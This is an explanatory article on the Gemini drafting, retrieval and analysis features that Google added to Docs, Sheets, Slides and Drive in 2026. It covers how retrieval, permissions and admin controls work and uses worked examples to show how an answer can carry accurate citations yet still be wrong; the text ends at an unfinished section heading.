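# Gemini drafting and analysis features in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive

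## What Google launched in March 2026 and what it built on

On March 10, 2026, Google released features that let its AI model, Gemini, draft documents, build spreadsheets, design slides and answer questions about stored files. Gemini draws on a person's own files, emails and chats, and on the web. The features are in four applications in Google Workspace, the company's office suite: Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive. Yulie Kwon Kim, vice president of product for Workspace, announced them to businesses in *Reimagining content creation with Gemini in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive* (2026). Google wrote a second post, *New ways to create faster with Gemini in Docs, Sheets, Slides*, for people with personal accounts.

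Each application gained something different:

- In Docs, Gemini could write a formatted first draft from a short description, and could edit a document so that its style or layout matched a model.
- In Sheets, it could build or edit an entire spreadsheet from a description, and fill table columns with generated text or data from the web.
- In Slides, it could make a single editable slide to match the rest of a presentation.
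- In Drive, a search could return a written answer with citations above the list of files, and a feature called Ask Gemini took longer questions about files, emails and calendar entries.

At launch, Google opened the beta only to subscribers of Google AI Pro and Ultra, its paid AI plans for personal accounts, and to businesses in a test program called Gemini Alpha. According to VentureBeat, Gemini Alpha is off by default, so employees could use the new tools only if their company's administrator switched it on. All the features worked only in English at first, and the Drive features only in the United States.

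### How Gemini produces text, and why it can be wrong

Workspace also includes Gmail, Calendar and the messaging service Chat. Google counts more than 3 billion Workspace users and 11 million paying customers, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google's Gemini AI wants to do the busywork in Docs and Sheets*. Gemini is both a family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them inside these applications. People usually reach the assistant through a side panel that opens beside a file or inbox. The instruction they type or speak there is called a prompt.

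The assistant uses large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Further training makes it better at following instructions. When someone uses the assistant, the software gives the model the prompt and any other material it has fetched. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats several hundred times for a page of prose. In an application such as Sheets, the model can also generate formulas and editing commands, which the application carries out.

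One of Google's sample prompts from the launch asks for a neighborhood newsletter based on the minutes of a January homeowners' association meeting and a list of upcoming events. Given only the prompt, a model would rely on what such newsletters usually contain, and it might describe a vote on road repairs that never took place. If the software also gives the model the minutes, the output is much more likely to include the real decisions and dates. Giving a model specific source material to base its answer on is called grounding.

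The model generates text one token at a time, and no step in that calculation checks whether a sentence is true. The same procedure produces true and invented dates in equally smooth prose, so errors of this kind (often called hallucinations) are hard to spot by reading alone. Better training and automatic checks make them rarer. Grounding also helps, but the software may fetch last year's minutes, the minutes may contain a mistake, or the model may fill a gap between two documents with a guess. On its help page for drafting documents, Google warns that Gemini features may suggest inaccurate information and tells people not to rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice. In longform.social's *Google embeds Gemini AI deeper into Workspace apps* (2026), Amy Machado, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, said that accuracy is a top challenge for generative AI and that even the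 most sophisticated tools will not be widely adopted without users' trust.

### The earlier features

By March 2026, Google had been adding generative writing tools to Docs for three years. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, announced the first of them in March 2023 in *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace* (2023). It let a small group of testers type a topic in Gmail or Docs, get a draft, and then lengthen it, shorten it or change its tone. In August, Google (2023) released the tool as Help me write to customers who paid for the Duet AI add-on. In Docs it worked from a few typed words, while in Gmail it also used earlier messages in the thread to draft a reply, a limited early form of grounding. Google renamed Duet AI to Gemini in February 2024, as Pappu (2024) announced in *New ways Google Workspace customers can use Gemini*.

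Google then made the side panel generally available in Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive on June 24, 2024 (Google, 2024). From the start, Gemini could use a person's emails and documents to summarize several Drive files at once, write formulas, set up a table or generate a new slide. Access to private material and slide generation therefore both predate the March 2026 launch.

The name "Help me create", central to the March announcement for Docs, also predated it. In December 2024, Google introduced a feature with that name that turned one prompt into a full document with a cover image, tables and styled text (Google, 2024). It lacked capabilities that the later version added. Users had to name every source file in the prompt, with an "@" sign before the filename. According to the help page for that version, it could not bring in web search results, and it took only content from the named files,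 not their structure or style, so someone who wanted this year's proposal to look like last year's still had to copy the old file and overwrite it.

Spreadsheets got tools of their own in 2025. In June Google (2025) introduced the AI function, a formula that asks Gemini to generate the content of a cell. A shop that keeps customer messages in column C can enter this in an empty cell:

`=AI("Categorize the customer inquiry as a compliment, exchange request, or return request.", C2)`

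Gemini then labels the message in C2, and the same formula in the rows below labels the others. The function returned only text and covered at most 200 selected cells per run. It also didn't recalculate by itself, as people expect a formula to do. If someone edited the message in C2, the old label stayed, marked as out of date, until that person refreshed the cell.

On October 14 Google (2025) connected the function to Google Search so that it could draw on current web pages. Two days later Google (2025) enabled Gemini in Sheets to carry out several steps from a single prompt. Users previously had to split a large job into separate requests. Now they could ask Gemini in one prompt to give a plain project tracker drop-down menus for status and priority, a formula column counting the days to each due date, a column of checkboxes and a frozen header row. Gemini could also delete rows that met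 a condition, highlight others and add a notes column in response to one prompt.

More than four months before the March launch, users could already generate a presentation from one prompt in the Gemini app, Google's separate chat application, though not in Slides itself. In May, Google (2025) had made the app's connections to Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar generally available. In *Generate presentations in the Gemini app* (2025), dated October 28, Google announced that the app could make a full set of slides, with a theme and pictures, from a prompt or an uploaded source. Users then exported the result to Slides to finish it.

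### What changed in March

Most of the parts already existed. The March release combined them, so Gemini could now search several applications for relevant material and turn it into a complete, formatted file in the application where the person was working. Google gave the example of someone moving to Chicago who asks Sheets for a packing checklist by room, a contact list for utilities and a table of the moving company quotes in their inbox. The 2025 tools could have helped format or sort the table, but the person would first have had to find the emails and copy out the prices.

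Docs changed in a similar way. Instead of listing filenames, a person could describe the document and let Gemini find the relevant files. In Kim's example, a person asks for a marketing plan modeled on past campaigns that did well, and Gemini finds the details across Workspace, structures the document and applies the styles. This saves work, but a person who didn't choose the files has to check which campaigns Gemini used and whether they did well.

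Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group, quoted by longform.social, called the March features "incremental improvements more than revolutionary". Mike Leone of the research firm Omdia found them solid but not groundbreaking, since AI writing and slide generation had been around for a while. He thought the interesting part was how Gemini pulls from Gmail, Drive, Chat and Calendar to build a first draft. The release history supports both assessments. It also suggests that the value of the March features depends heavily on whether Gemini picks the right material, because the drafting and formatting tools already existed.

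Despite this integration, people still had to go to Docs to prompt Gemini for a document and to Sheets to prompt it for a spreadsheet. Google removed that restriction only on September 9, with *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), which let people start such work from Chat, Gmail, Drive, Docs or Slides.

### What worked at launch and what Google only promised

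The largest missing feature was making a full presentation in Slides from one prompt. On March 10, Gemini could add one slide at a time to a deck. Kim said people would "soon" be able to make a whole deck, with content from Workspace files and in their company's own style.

Google's post for personal accounts begins its passage on Slides by listing "entire presentations from scratch" among the things Gemini generates, but marks the feature as "coming soon" only further down, so some readers could easily have missed that it wasn't yet available. SiliconANGLE's *Google enhances Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive with deeper Gemini integration* (2026) incorrectly reported that the update allowed Gemini to generate entire presentations. The Next Web's *Google brings Gemini deeper into Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive* (2026) correctly reported that the feature was still to come and had no confirmed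 date. Google (2026) began releasing it gradually on June 29, a little under four months after the announcement.

Google also promised more languages, without naming a date, and told businesses outside the test program to expect general availability, meaning release to all eligible customers, "in the coming months". On April 22, Google (2026) announced the wider release of the Docs features, and most of the other features reached general availability the same day.

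### Google's reasons and its competition with Microsoft

Google said it built these features because people lose time before the real work begins. Kim wrote that the first step is often the hardest, especially when the source material is spread over emails, folders and chats, and told reporters that the biggest hurdle for many office workers is manual preparation. Google was already making part of this argument in 2023, when it promoted Help me write as a way around "conquering a blank page". The emphasis on gathering material is newer and fits what the March features do. Neither launch post includes a figure for the time lost. The nearest thing to evidence came from Frank Tisellano, who leads the Docs product and told Fast Company Middle East that more than a third of Docs files start as copies of another document. That is a good reason to build a tool that copies a layout, but it does not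 measure how long people spend searching their inboxes.

One day before Google's launch, Microsoft announced in *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026) that its rival assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, could create and edit files inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint using a person's files, meetings and chats. The Word and Excel features were already generally available. Machado judged the two companies level on document creation but put Microsoft ahead on work that runs across several applications. Copilot costs $30 per user per month, according to *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI* (Kahn, 2026), while Google has included Gemini in its business plans since January 2025. Businesses were slow to buy Copilot at first. In January, Microsoft claimed 15 million paid seats, about one for every thirty of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365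 subscribers, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Law (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* that the number had passed 30 million by late July.

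## How Gemini finds material in files, emails and the web

Grounding works only if the software finds the right files and gives their text to the model. Engineers call this step retrieval.

Google's *The life of a prompt* (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024) describes four stages. Gemini retrieves relevant content that the user has access to, the software passes it to the model, the model writes a response, and the organization's security rules apply when the user inserts that response into a document. *Workspace Intelligence*, Google's white paper on the retrieval system it announced on April 22, 2026, gives much more detail about the early stages. Google still leaves out many engineering choices, and the best guide to those is the usual design of such systems, though Google's may differ.

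### One request, step by step

Suppose that in December 2026 a marketing manager at a small clothing company asks Gemini for customer feedback from last winter. Google promoted the Drive features in March with nearly the same request, according to 9to5Google's *Google Drive adding AI Overviews as Gemini upgraded in Slides, Sheets* (2026). Three files in this imaginary company's Drive might match:

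- "Buyer survey, Dec–Feb" is a spreadsheet of responses from last winter. The most common complaint is that the coats run small.
- "Customer feedback, winter 2024–25" is a report from the winter before. The most common complaint is late delivery.
- "Winter party feedback" is a page of notes on the catering at a staff event.

She needs the survey.

Users partly control where Gemini searches. According to Google's help page on sources, they can add particular Docs, Sheets, Slides or PDFs, which Gemini then prioritizes for the whole conversation. They can also switch searches of Drive, Gmail, Chat and the web on or off. In a new conversation in Drive, Gemini searches Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar by default, but not the web. If a user turns on web search, Google submits only the relevant part of the prompt. According to Google's Privacy Hub, Gemini then looks this up in Google's index of the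 web and does not crawl live sites from the systems of the user's company.

Within those limits, the software plans the search by working out which folders to check and which people might have the answer, according to a shorter Google guide to Workspace Intelligence. If the first search finds too little, the system searches again, perhaps for recent updates from a project's leader. Google doesn't show what such a plan looks like. For the manager's request, a sensible plan would be to turn "last winter" into a range of dates, then search Drive for surveys and Gmail for complaints.

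A simple keyword search looks for the words in the query, so it misses the survey, which has "buyer", "responses" and "Dec–Feb" where the manager typed "customer", "feedback" and "winter". It returns the old report and the party notes instead.

Semantic search compares meanings. An embedding model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Google computes embeddings for stored material in the background, so when a request arrives, the software only has to convert the query and find the closest stored embeddings. In Google's example, a search for "Q3 revenue projections" finds a document titled "Fall Financial Estimates".

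Google doesn't say how it measures closeness. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the total by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no readable labels, but a simplified example can use three, standing for customer opinion, winter and catering. Suppose the manager's query is (0.8, 0.6, 0), with a length of 1, and the survey is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), with a length of about 0.99. The survey's score is then (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.99), or about 0.97.

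| File | Query words it contains | Invented embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer feedback, winter 2024–25 | 3 of 3 | (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| Buyer survey, Dec–Feb | 0 of 3 | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.97 |
| Winter party feedback | 2 of 3 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.51 |

The survey now ranks far above the party notes. The old report still comes first even though it is from the wrong year, because it covers the right subject and embeddings tend to represent subjects better than dates. Search systems often add date filters for this reason, and they often keep some keyword matching because it works better than embeddings for surnames and invoice numbers.

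Google does document two other aids to ranking. One is a knowledge graph, which maps how people, files and projects relate to each other, and the other is the user's recent activity. If someone asks for "the latest project matrix" a few minutes after reading one such file and discussing it in a chat, the system ranks that file much higher. This should usually help, but it would hurt the manager's results if she had opened the 2024–25 report that morning to copy its layout, because that report would then rank higher.

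Gemini can retrieve only what the user has permission to open. Google says Gemini cannot read a file for a user who could not find it through an ordinary search. Gemini also skips files that company policy bars the user from downloading, printing or copying. It cannot read files under client-side encryption, for which only the customer holds the key. Google doesn't specify when Gemini checks permissions. Such systems often check during the search, so files the user can't open are never ranked.

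As a result, two colleagues can ask the same question and get different answers, and Gemini won't reveal to either of them that a better file exists in a folder they can't open. The rule also doesn't protect a file that someone has shared too widely by mistake.

The software then cuts down what it found. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Chilakapati and Camery put Gemini's at 2 million tokens in 2024, enough for about 3,000 pages. A company's Drive can hold far more than that. Google, which aims for responses within a few seconds, says fetching everything would overwhelm the window and make people wait too long. The software therefore scores the material, compresses it and removes clutter such as extra links and messy email chains.

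Google gives no details of the compression. Many systems split long files into passages of a few hundred words and send only the highest-scoring ones to the model. If Gemini does the same, the model might receive forty survey comments but not the note on another tab saying that only wholesale buyers took part.

Google warns that if the sources are too many or too long, Gemini may base its response on only some of the content. This matters most for questions about a whole collection. For example, Gemini can report that several buyers complained about sizes from a few passages of feedback, but it would need every buyer's feedback to report that nobody complained about the price. The user can't easily tell whether it received all of it.

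Finally, the model writes an answer from the prompt and the selected material. In Ask Gemini, a small number at the end of a sentence identifies the file the information came from, and the user can open that file from the citation.

Google doesn't explain how it attaches these numbers. In some systems, the software labels each passage and the model generates the label along with the sentence. In others, a second program matches finished sentences to passages. Either method can produce errors. Google says Gemini may leave out a source it used, cite a document it didn't directly use for that piece of information, or make up a source.

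When Gemini accesses files to answer a query, Drive logs an event for each one, according to Google's *Privacy, Security, Data Governance, & Compliance White Paper* (2025). Administrators can check the log to see which files Gemini opened, but it doesn't show which passages shaped the answer.

### How a wrong answer can carry accurate citations

Now suppose the colleague who ran the survey never shared it with the manager. Gemini finds the 2024–25 report, which closely matches her request, and answers that customers mainly complained about late delivery. She clicks the citation and finds that the report supports the answer, but it covers the wrong winter. The company might then pay for faster shipping without fixing its coats, which run small.

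The same error can occur when she has access to both files. The old report has the higher similarity score, so it may be the only one that reaches the model. If both reach it, the model may merge them into an answer that lists late delivery and small sizes as customer complaints, with a citation for each. This error is harder to spot because half of the answer is right.

The manager can catch an invented source or a misquoted figure by opening the cited file, but this won't show her that a newer file exists. To catch that, she has to check the report's date and consider whether she would expect a more recent one. She can also put the dates in her prompt or, if she knows about the survey, add it by name. Both require some of the work that automatic search was supposed to remove.

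Google says it tests retrieval with automated evaluations on synthetic data, partly to keep customers' content confidential. Its white paper doesn't include the results, so readers can't use it to estimate how often Gemini misses the right file.

### AI Overviews in Drive

Drive offers two ways to ask a question. The quicker one is AI Overviews, which works from the ordinary search bar. When a person types a question there, a short answer with citations may appear above the results. Depending on the question, the answer can be a single fact, a project summary or a list of documents, according to Google's *AI Overviews in Drive now generally available* (2026).

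People can also describe a file whose name they have forgotten. Google's *Search & retrieve your files in Drive with Gemini* gives the example of asking for the PDF about marketing strategy that Josh emailed last week. A keyword search could easily miss this file, because the sender's name and the date are in the email and may not be in the PDF.

Checkboxes control which sources AI Overviews uses: Drive files, Gmail attachments and links, Chat uploads and links, and Calendar attachments and links. Judging by these labels, the feature looks for files rather than message text. Ask Gemini is probably better for finding a complaint that a customer typed into the body of an email.

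The checkboxes don't affect the standard search results, so if an overview cites a report from 2024–25, the manager can scan the list below it for something newer. The survey may not be there if that list still depends on matching words.

AI Overviews was at first available only on the web. Google began adding it to Drive's Android and iOS apps on June 26, according to Google's *AI Overviews in Drive now available on mobile* (2026). To use it, people must have Workspace smart features turned on, a personal setting that controls whether Google may use their content for personalized features.

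### Ask Gemini and shared projects

Clicking Ask Gemini on an overview opens a full-screen view for longer conversations and carries over the search and its source files. There, users can ask follow-up questions, compare files and choose sources more precisely. In one sample task from Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis*, a user prepares for a client meeting by adding a pitch deck, the client's emails and old contracts, then asking for a list of requirements to raise.

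The manager could add the survey and a folder of product reviews. The "Let Gemini search for sources" setting lets Gemini look beyond them, and she can limit that search to particular applications. With the setting off, Gemini should use only what she added. Gemini may suggest other files, but it doesn't use them until she adds them.

She can also uncheck a source to leave it out temporarily, but Gemini can still refer to sources from earlier in the same conversation. If it has already used the 2024–25 report, Google advises starting a new conversation and selecting the sources again.

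Drive saves these conversations, so she can return to them. She can also turn a set of sources into a project and hold separate conversations about the same files. A project lists the sources without moving the files. Google's *Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026) says that the feature never copies files and that existing access permissions still apply.

Google's *Share your Gemini sources using Drive projects* explains how that design determines the way sharing works. When the manager shares a project, her colleagues get the list of sources and start with blank conversations of their own. They don't see her questions or Gemini's answers, so she has to copy out anything she wants them to read. Editors can add and remove files and share the project with others. Viewers can ask questions and switch sources on or off for themselves, but they can't change the list.

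Sharing a project does not give people access to the files in it. If a colleague isn't allowed to open the survey, Gemini won't use it in that person's conversations. Emails stay private to whoever added them. Editors see only how many there are, and Gemini doesn't use them to answer anyone else's prompts.

This protects private material, but it makes a project less useful as a shared knowledge base. Suppose the manager's project contains the survey, the old report and six emails from unhappy customers. Her answer draws on all of them, while a colleague who can't open the survey or the emails gets an answer based only on the old report. Before a team relies on a project, someone should check that every member can open the files and save important emails as documents.

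### What Workspace Intelligence adds, and what administrators can turn off

By 2024, Gemini could search for material on its own. In Chilakapati and Camery's example, Gemini looks through emails and earlier presentations when asked to summarize third-quarter sales. But people often still had to name the source files themselves, as with the first version of "Help me create". In October 2025, Google made this easier in the Docs side panel by letting people select files already linked in a document instead of adding each one separately (Google, 2025).

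Workspace Intelligence makes automatic search standard. Google said in *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) that the system would draw on a person's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive for all generative AI tasks in Workspace, so that the person wouldn't have to supply context each time. Some of this was already in the March beta. With the April announcement, Google extended it across Workspace and gave administrators controls for it.

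The system also allows vaguer prompts. *Introducing Workspace Intelligence* (Kim, 2026) describes it as turning scattered emails, chats and files into a knowledge graph. The graph and the record of recent activity are meant to let someone leave a video call and ask for an email "based on the meeting I just had". The software then looks up the calendar event, the attendees and the notes.

*Spend less time prompting* (Curtis, 2026) presents the system as a replacement for writing long prompts and tagging individual files. But someone who tags no files has to work out afterward which sources the answer used, from citations that may be incomplete. Google says that Gemini searches only the sources a person has selected, but may use activity and other data from across Workspace to prioritize what it finds. Switching off Gmail search therefore may not stop Gmail activity from affecting which Drive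 file comes first.

Administrators can turn off four sources: Gmail, Calendar, Chat, and Drive and Docs (which also covers Sheets, Slides and PDFs). All four are on by default. According to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, the setting can apply to the whole organization or to particular departments or groups, and changes can take up to 48 hours.

Turning off a source stops Gemini from searching it, but doesn't stop Gemini from reading an item that the user names or has open. If the clothing company turned off Drive as a source, Gemini would no longer find the survey when the manager made a general request for customer feedback. Gemini would still use the survey if she named it in her prompt, or opened it and asked a question in the side panel.

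A company can use the setting to stop Gemini from bringing up old chats unprompted, but not to keep a confidential file away from Gemini. For that, the company needs tighter permissions, a ban on downloading and copying, or client-side encryption. The setting also doesn't cover the separate Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a research tool formerly called NotebookLM.

Google recommends leaving every source on, and some features may stop working without them:

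- Without Gmail, people may lose the AI answers in Gmail search and AI Inbox, which picks out urgent messages and tasks.
- Without Calendar, Gemini may not be able to read calendars or schedule events from other applications.
- Without Drive and Docs, projects may disappear.

Google also reserves the right to make a feature depend on a source that is now optional for it, so an administrator who turns off a source may lose more features over time. Individuals can switch off Workspace smart features, but this disables all of Gemini in Workspace for them, including the writing tools.

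### Email threads, notebooks and outside services

Ask Gemini could search Gmail from the start, but people could initially add only files and folders as fixed sources. On June 3, Google began letting them add Gmail threads too (*Gmail as a source in Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available*, 2026). If the clothing company's most useful feedback is in one long exchange with a retailer, the manager can now add that thread to make sure it is among the sources.

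She has to find the thread herself first. Android Authority reported that the option to add a thread opens a search bar for finding it by keyword. The same kind of search missed the survey, but it works well enough for someone who remembers the retailer's name.

In September, Docs added the option to use a notebook from Gemini Notebook as a source, according to Google's weekly summary in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes*. Gemini Notebook lets people collect documents on a subject and ask questions about them. Someone who has collected market research there can now use it for a draft in Docs without adding the files again. Because a person chose the material, the draft is less likely to draw on an outdated report, as long as somebody keeps the notebook current.

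Much business information is stored outside Workspace. The clothing company might keep its complaints in HubSpot, which stores customer records, and its refunds in the accounting program QuickBooks. In the April post, Kim announced connections to Asana, Jira and Salesforce through Ask Gemini in Chat. In a second post that day, *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next '26*, Kim (2026) said importing data into Sheets from services such as HubSpot and Salesforce was becoming easier.

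A broader set of connections followed in September. Releasebot's copy of the weekly summary for September 18 lists Asana, Atlassian Rovo, HubSpot, Mailchimp, QuickBooks, Monday and Salesforce, which people can use through Gemini in Sheets, Gmail, Drive, Docs, Chat and other apps. The connections use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for exchanging data and requests between AI systems and other software.

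Google also uses the protocol to let other companies' AI tools work with Workspace content. It gave developers a preview in April, and in late November it announced general availability and new controls for administrators.

These connections could help the manager, since a search of Drive won't find a complaint that exists only in HubSpot. If nobody has connected HubSpot, Gemini can still write a confident-sounding summary that omits the complaint, using only the files it has.

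### Creating a file from another application

With the September 9 release, the manager can ask for slides about the feedback without leaving Drive. Google's sample prompts for Ask Gemini in Drive include a request for a presentation of customer insights based on a project's spreadsheets, reports and emails. Gemini makes the file in the background and saves it to Drive.

Daley (2026) gave several examples in *Less switching, more flow*. In one, someone reviewing a project folder in Drive asks for a spreadsheet of material costs, and Gemini combines the folder's contents with relevant data from other sources the person has chosen. In another, someone in Gmail turns a long email thread into a brief in Docs. Gemini adds related files, emails and chats, then puts a link to the finished document in the side panel. Daley also said that Gemini might ask clarifying questions before making a presentation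 from Chat, and that it would later ask such questions in the other applications.

The same release covers actions as well as files. People can ask Gemini to email the sales team for feedback from within a document, or to find a meeting time from within Chat. They can also request "deep research", which in Google's example compares a blog post with a company's earlier content and with what competitors have published.

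Before Gemini sends an email or schedules a meeting, it shows a preview card where the user can check, edit and confirm the details. Google describes no such step for new files, which go straight to Drive for the user to review. This is reasonable because an unshared draft does little harm. But the manager who once read a two-sentence answer with a citation may now receive ten finished slides about late deliveries, and she has more to check before presenting them.

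## Drafting and revising documents in Docs

In March, Google added four writing tools to Docs. "Help me create" writes a first draft from a description, and "Match doc format" gives a draft the structure and look of another file. "Help me write" changes existing text, and "Match writing style" makes the tone consistent. The tools are in a new bar at the bottom of the document and in the side panel, which has more room for long answers.

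One of Google's own examples suits all four. In Google's *New ways to create faster with Gemini*, someone going to Nashville has a favorite itinerary template, and Gemini fills it with flight, hotel and rental car details from their emails. Suppose that Dana is making this trip with her brother in November 2026, and that the airline has moved their flight since she booked it. Her inbox contains four relevant emails:

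| Email | Received | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Flight confirmation | September 8 | Arrive Thursday, November 12, 3:10 p.m. |
| Airline schedule change | October 6 | Arrive Friday, November 13, 3:10 p.m. |
| Hotel booking | October 7 | Friday, November 13 to Monday, November 16 |
| Car reservation | October 7 | Pick up Friday, November 13, 4 p.m. |

She also has the itinerary from last year's trip to Denver, which she wants to use as the template. The correct arrival date is Friday, but the original confirmation still has Thursday.

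### Help me create

Dana opens a new document and types a description of what she wants. She can choose the sources herself or let Gemini search for the emails. Gemini then writes a complete draft with headings, text styles and smart chips, which are interactive links to things such as people, files and dates.

Gemini could pick up the wrong date here and write that Dana lands on Thursday. It might find the flight confirmation but miss the schedule change, especially if the airline gave that email a vague subject line. Even with both emails, it might use the earlier one.

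She could notice the error by reading the whole itinerary, because it has no hotel for Thursday night and no car until Friday afternoon. But this works only because she booked the hotel and car after the airline moved the flight. If she had booked everything in September, all three reservations would be for Thursday and the draft would look fine.

Dana can also check the sources. APH Networks' *Google's New AI Features* describes a "sources" tab in the side panel that shows where Gemini found the details of an itinerary, such as a flight confirmation email. That email will seem to confirm Thursday. The schedule change isn't on the list, which is a useful clue, but Dana will notice that only if she remembers receiving it.

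With only a list of sources, she also has to work out which email supports which line. But drafts made from a notebook in Gemini Notebook have had inline citations since September, according to Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements.

"Help me create" can also fail when no source contains the information it needs. One of Google's sample prompts is for babysitter instructions that include each child's allergies and emergency contacts. If neither the prompt nor any file or email supplies these details, as the sample prompt doesn't, Gemini should leave the entries blank, but it might fill them with something plausible or omit a real allergy that nobody wrote down. Google's sample prompt for a blank bakery financial report template is much safer because the template needs headings but no facts.

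### Match doc format

Dana has to choose her template before she asks for the draft. She opens an empty tab in her document, selects "Match doc format", picks the Denver itinerary and then types her description. Google (2026) said in April that Gemini generates new content that follows the chosen file's fonts, colors, headings and table columns.

Google says more than a third of Docs files start as copies. Format matching is meant to reduce the work of adapting those copies, according to Engadget's *Google brings Gemini-powered content creation tools to Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive*. Someone who copies last year's itinerary has to replace every flight, address and confirmation number, and anything they overlook stays in the new version. Gemini can save them much of that work by generating the new entries in the old layout.

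But the figure doesn't show how many of those people wanted only the layout. Some copy a file to keep its exact words, such as contract clauses a lawyer has approved. Others want a backup, or a separate copy of a worksheet for each student. Format matching is a poor substitute in these cases because Gemini regenerates the text and may change it.

The template can also introduce wrong dates. If the Denver trip began on a Thursday, its first heading might be "Thursday: arrival", and Gemini might keep that as part of the structure. It could also carry over the Denver hotel's checkout time. Google doesn't explain how Gemini separates a file's structure from its content, so Dana should compare the two itineraries and check any details that are the same in both.

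A template also affects which facts Gemini has to find. The Denver itinerary has a column for confirmation numbers, so the Nashville version needs a number for every booking. If the car company's email doesn't include one, an empty cell is correct but looks unfinished, and Gemini may fill it with a number from another email. Dana can catch this by checking each number against its booking, but probably not by skimming the page, since any string of letters and digits looks right.

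### Help me write and private suggestions

Dana can use Help me write to revise her draft without generating the whole document again. Her request can apply to the entire itinerary, a section she names in the prompt, or a passage she selects. A "Refine" button offers common changes such as rephrasing, shortening or making the text more formal. Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs* also gives examples that go beyond wording, such as turning a bulleted list into a three-column table or updating a timeline using yesterday's project email.

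Gemini shows its changes as suggestions in the document. Dana can accept them one at a time, accept them all or reject them all. Only she can see them until she accepts them. Kim says this keeps the user in full control.

Docs has long had a suggesting mode for human editors, but other people working on the file can see those suggestions. Only Dana sees Gemini's private suggestions, so her brother doesn't have to read wording she may reject, and he won't plan his day around a time she is still checking. The privacy also protects Dana, because Gemini can use her emails. A suggestion might include the price of the hotel or a remark from a private message, and she can reject it before he sees it. Once she accepts it, anyone with access to the itinerary can read it, even if they can't open the email it came from.

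This arrangement can't catch a false statement that Dana believes. Suppose she asks for a short summary at the top of the itinerary. Gemini copies the wrong date from the draft and suggests "We land in Nashville on Thursday at 3:10 p.m." She accepts it, and the mistake now appears twice. Her brother might have objected to the suggestion, but he sees it only after it has become ordinary text. He can't check it against her inbox either, though he may have his own email from the airline.

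Suggestions can also draw attention away from mistakes in text they leave unchanged. If Dana asks Gemini to shorten the itinerary, the suggestions mark what would change, but not the Thursday date, which stays the same. After reviewing twenty suggestions, she may feel she has checked the whole document when she has checked only the new wording. Accepting all suggestions at once is reasonable for a font change, but for dates and prices she should review them one by one with the source open.

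The wording of the request also matters. Google suggests prompts such as "Add evidence to my Research section", and Gemini can pull statistics and citations from files, emails or the web to support an argument. Someone who asks only for support may get accurate evidence for a weak claim and no mention of a report in the same folder that contradicts it. They could also ask for the best evidence against the claim. Dana could likewise ask Gemini whether all the dates in the itinerary agree. That might well reveal the missing hotel night, but a reply that everything agrees wouldn't prove that the dates are right.

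### Match writing style

Suppose Dana's brother adds restaurant tips in short, joking notes, while her entries are formal. Match writing style can analyze the document and suggest edits to make its voice consistent. Kim presents it mainly as a tool for co-workers whose shared drafts mix different styles.

People can also have Gemini match the style of another document. They add a file from Drive, and Gemini summarizes its tone, sentence structure, vocabulary and similar features in a line or two. Google's example is "Formal, objective, and direct. Concise phrasing but avoid acronyms." The person then confirms the summary or picks a different file, so they can catch a poor match before Gemini changes any text. But a summary this short could describe many writers. If Gemini relies on it alone, the result will have roughly the right level of formality but won't sound much like the original writer.

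The larger risk is that changing the tone also changes the meaning. Next to the flight, Dana's brother has written "Thursday?? I thought they moved us." A tool making the itinerary consistent in tone might replace this with "Arrival: Thursday, 3:10 p.m.", which reads better but removes the document's only warning that the flight may have changed. The edit appears as a suggestion, so Dana can still catch it, but she has to check the meaning as well as the style. The same problem occurs in business documents when "we expect to finish in June" becomes "we will finish in June".

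Google caps how often each person can use the two matching tools. By July, all four tools worked in 19 languages.

### Acting on comments

On July 28, Google added Gemini features for working with comments on a document. Gemini can summarize the comments, list open issues, draft replies, add its own comments and suggest edits that respond to feedback. At launch, only people who could edit the document could use these features, according to Google (2026). Android Authority briefly tried the summaries and the new comments and found that both worked quite well.

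Suppose Dana's brother comments that the flight now lands on Friday. Dana asks Gemini to update the itinerary based on his comment, and Gemini suggests an edit for her to accept. Gemini may correct the flight entry but leave "Thursday" in the summary at the top, so she should search the document for the old date. Her brother could also be wrong, so it would be better to ask Gemini to compare his comment with the airline's latest email than to rely on the comment alone.

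On the same day, Google announced that Gemini could create diagrams and infographics from a document's text. These images need to be checked separately. If Dana had already made an infographic of the trip, correcting the text might not correct the date in the image.

Gemini's replies and comments also need approval. In Google's instructions for testers, a user posts a drafted reply by clicking "Reply" and a suggested comment by clicking "Comment". Docs may offer a draft unprompted, for instance when a user clicks on an existing comment thread. This is convenient for a simple thank-you but riskier when a colleague has asked whether a figure is correct, because a ready-made "Yes, confirmed" makes it easy to answer without checking.

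Unlike private suggestions, comments can also involve a second reader. In one of Google's sample prompts, the user tells Gemini to add a comment asking a colleague to verify the statistics in a section. Dana could similarly have Gemini add a comment asking her brother to check the flight times against his own booking.

### Drafting by voice with Docs Live

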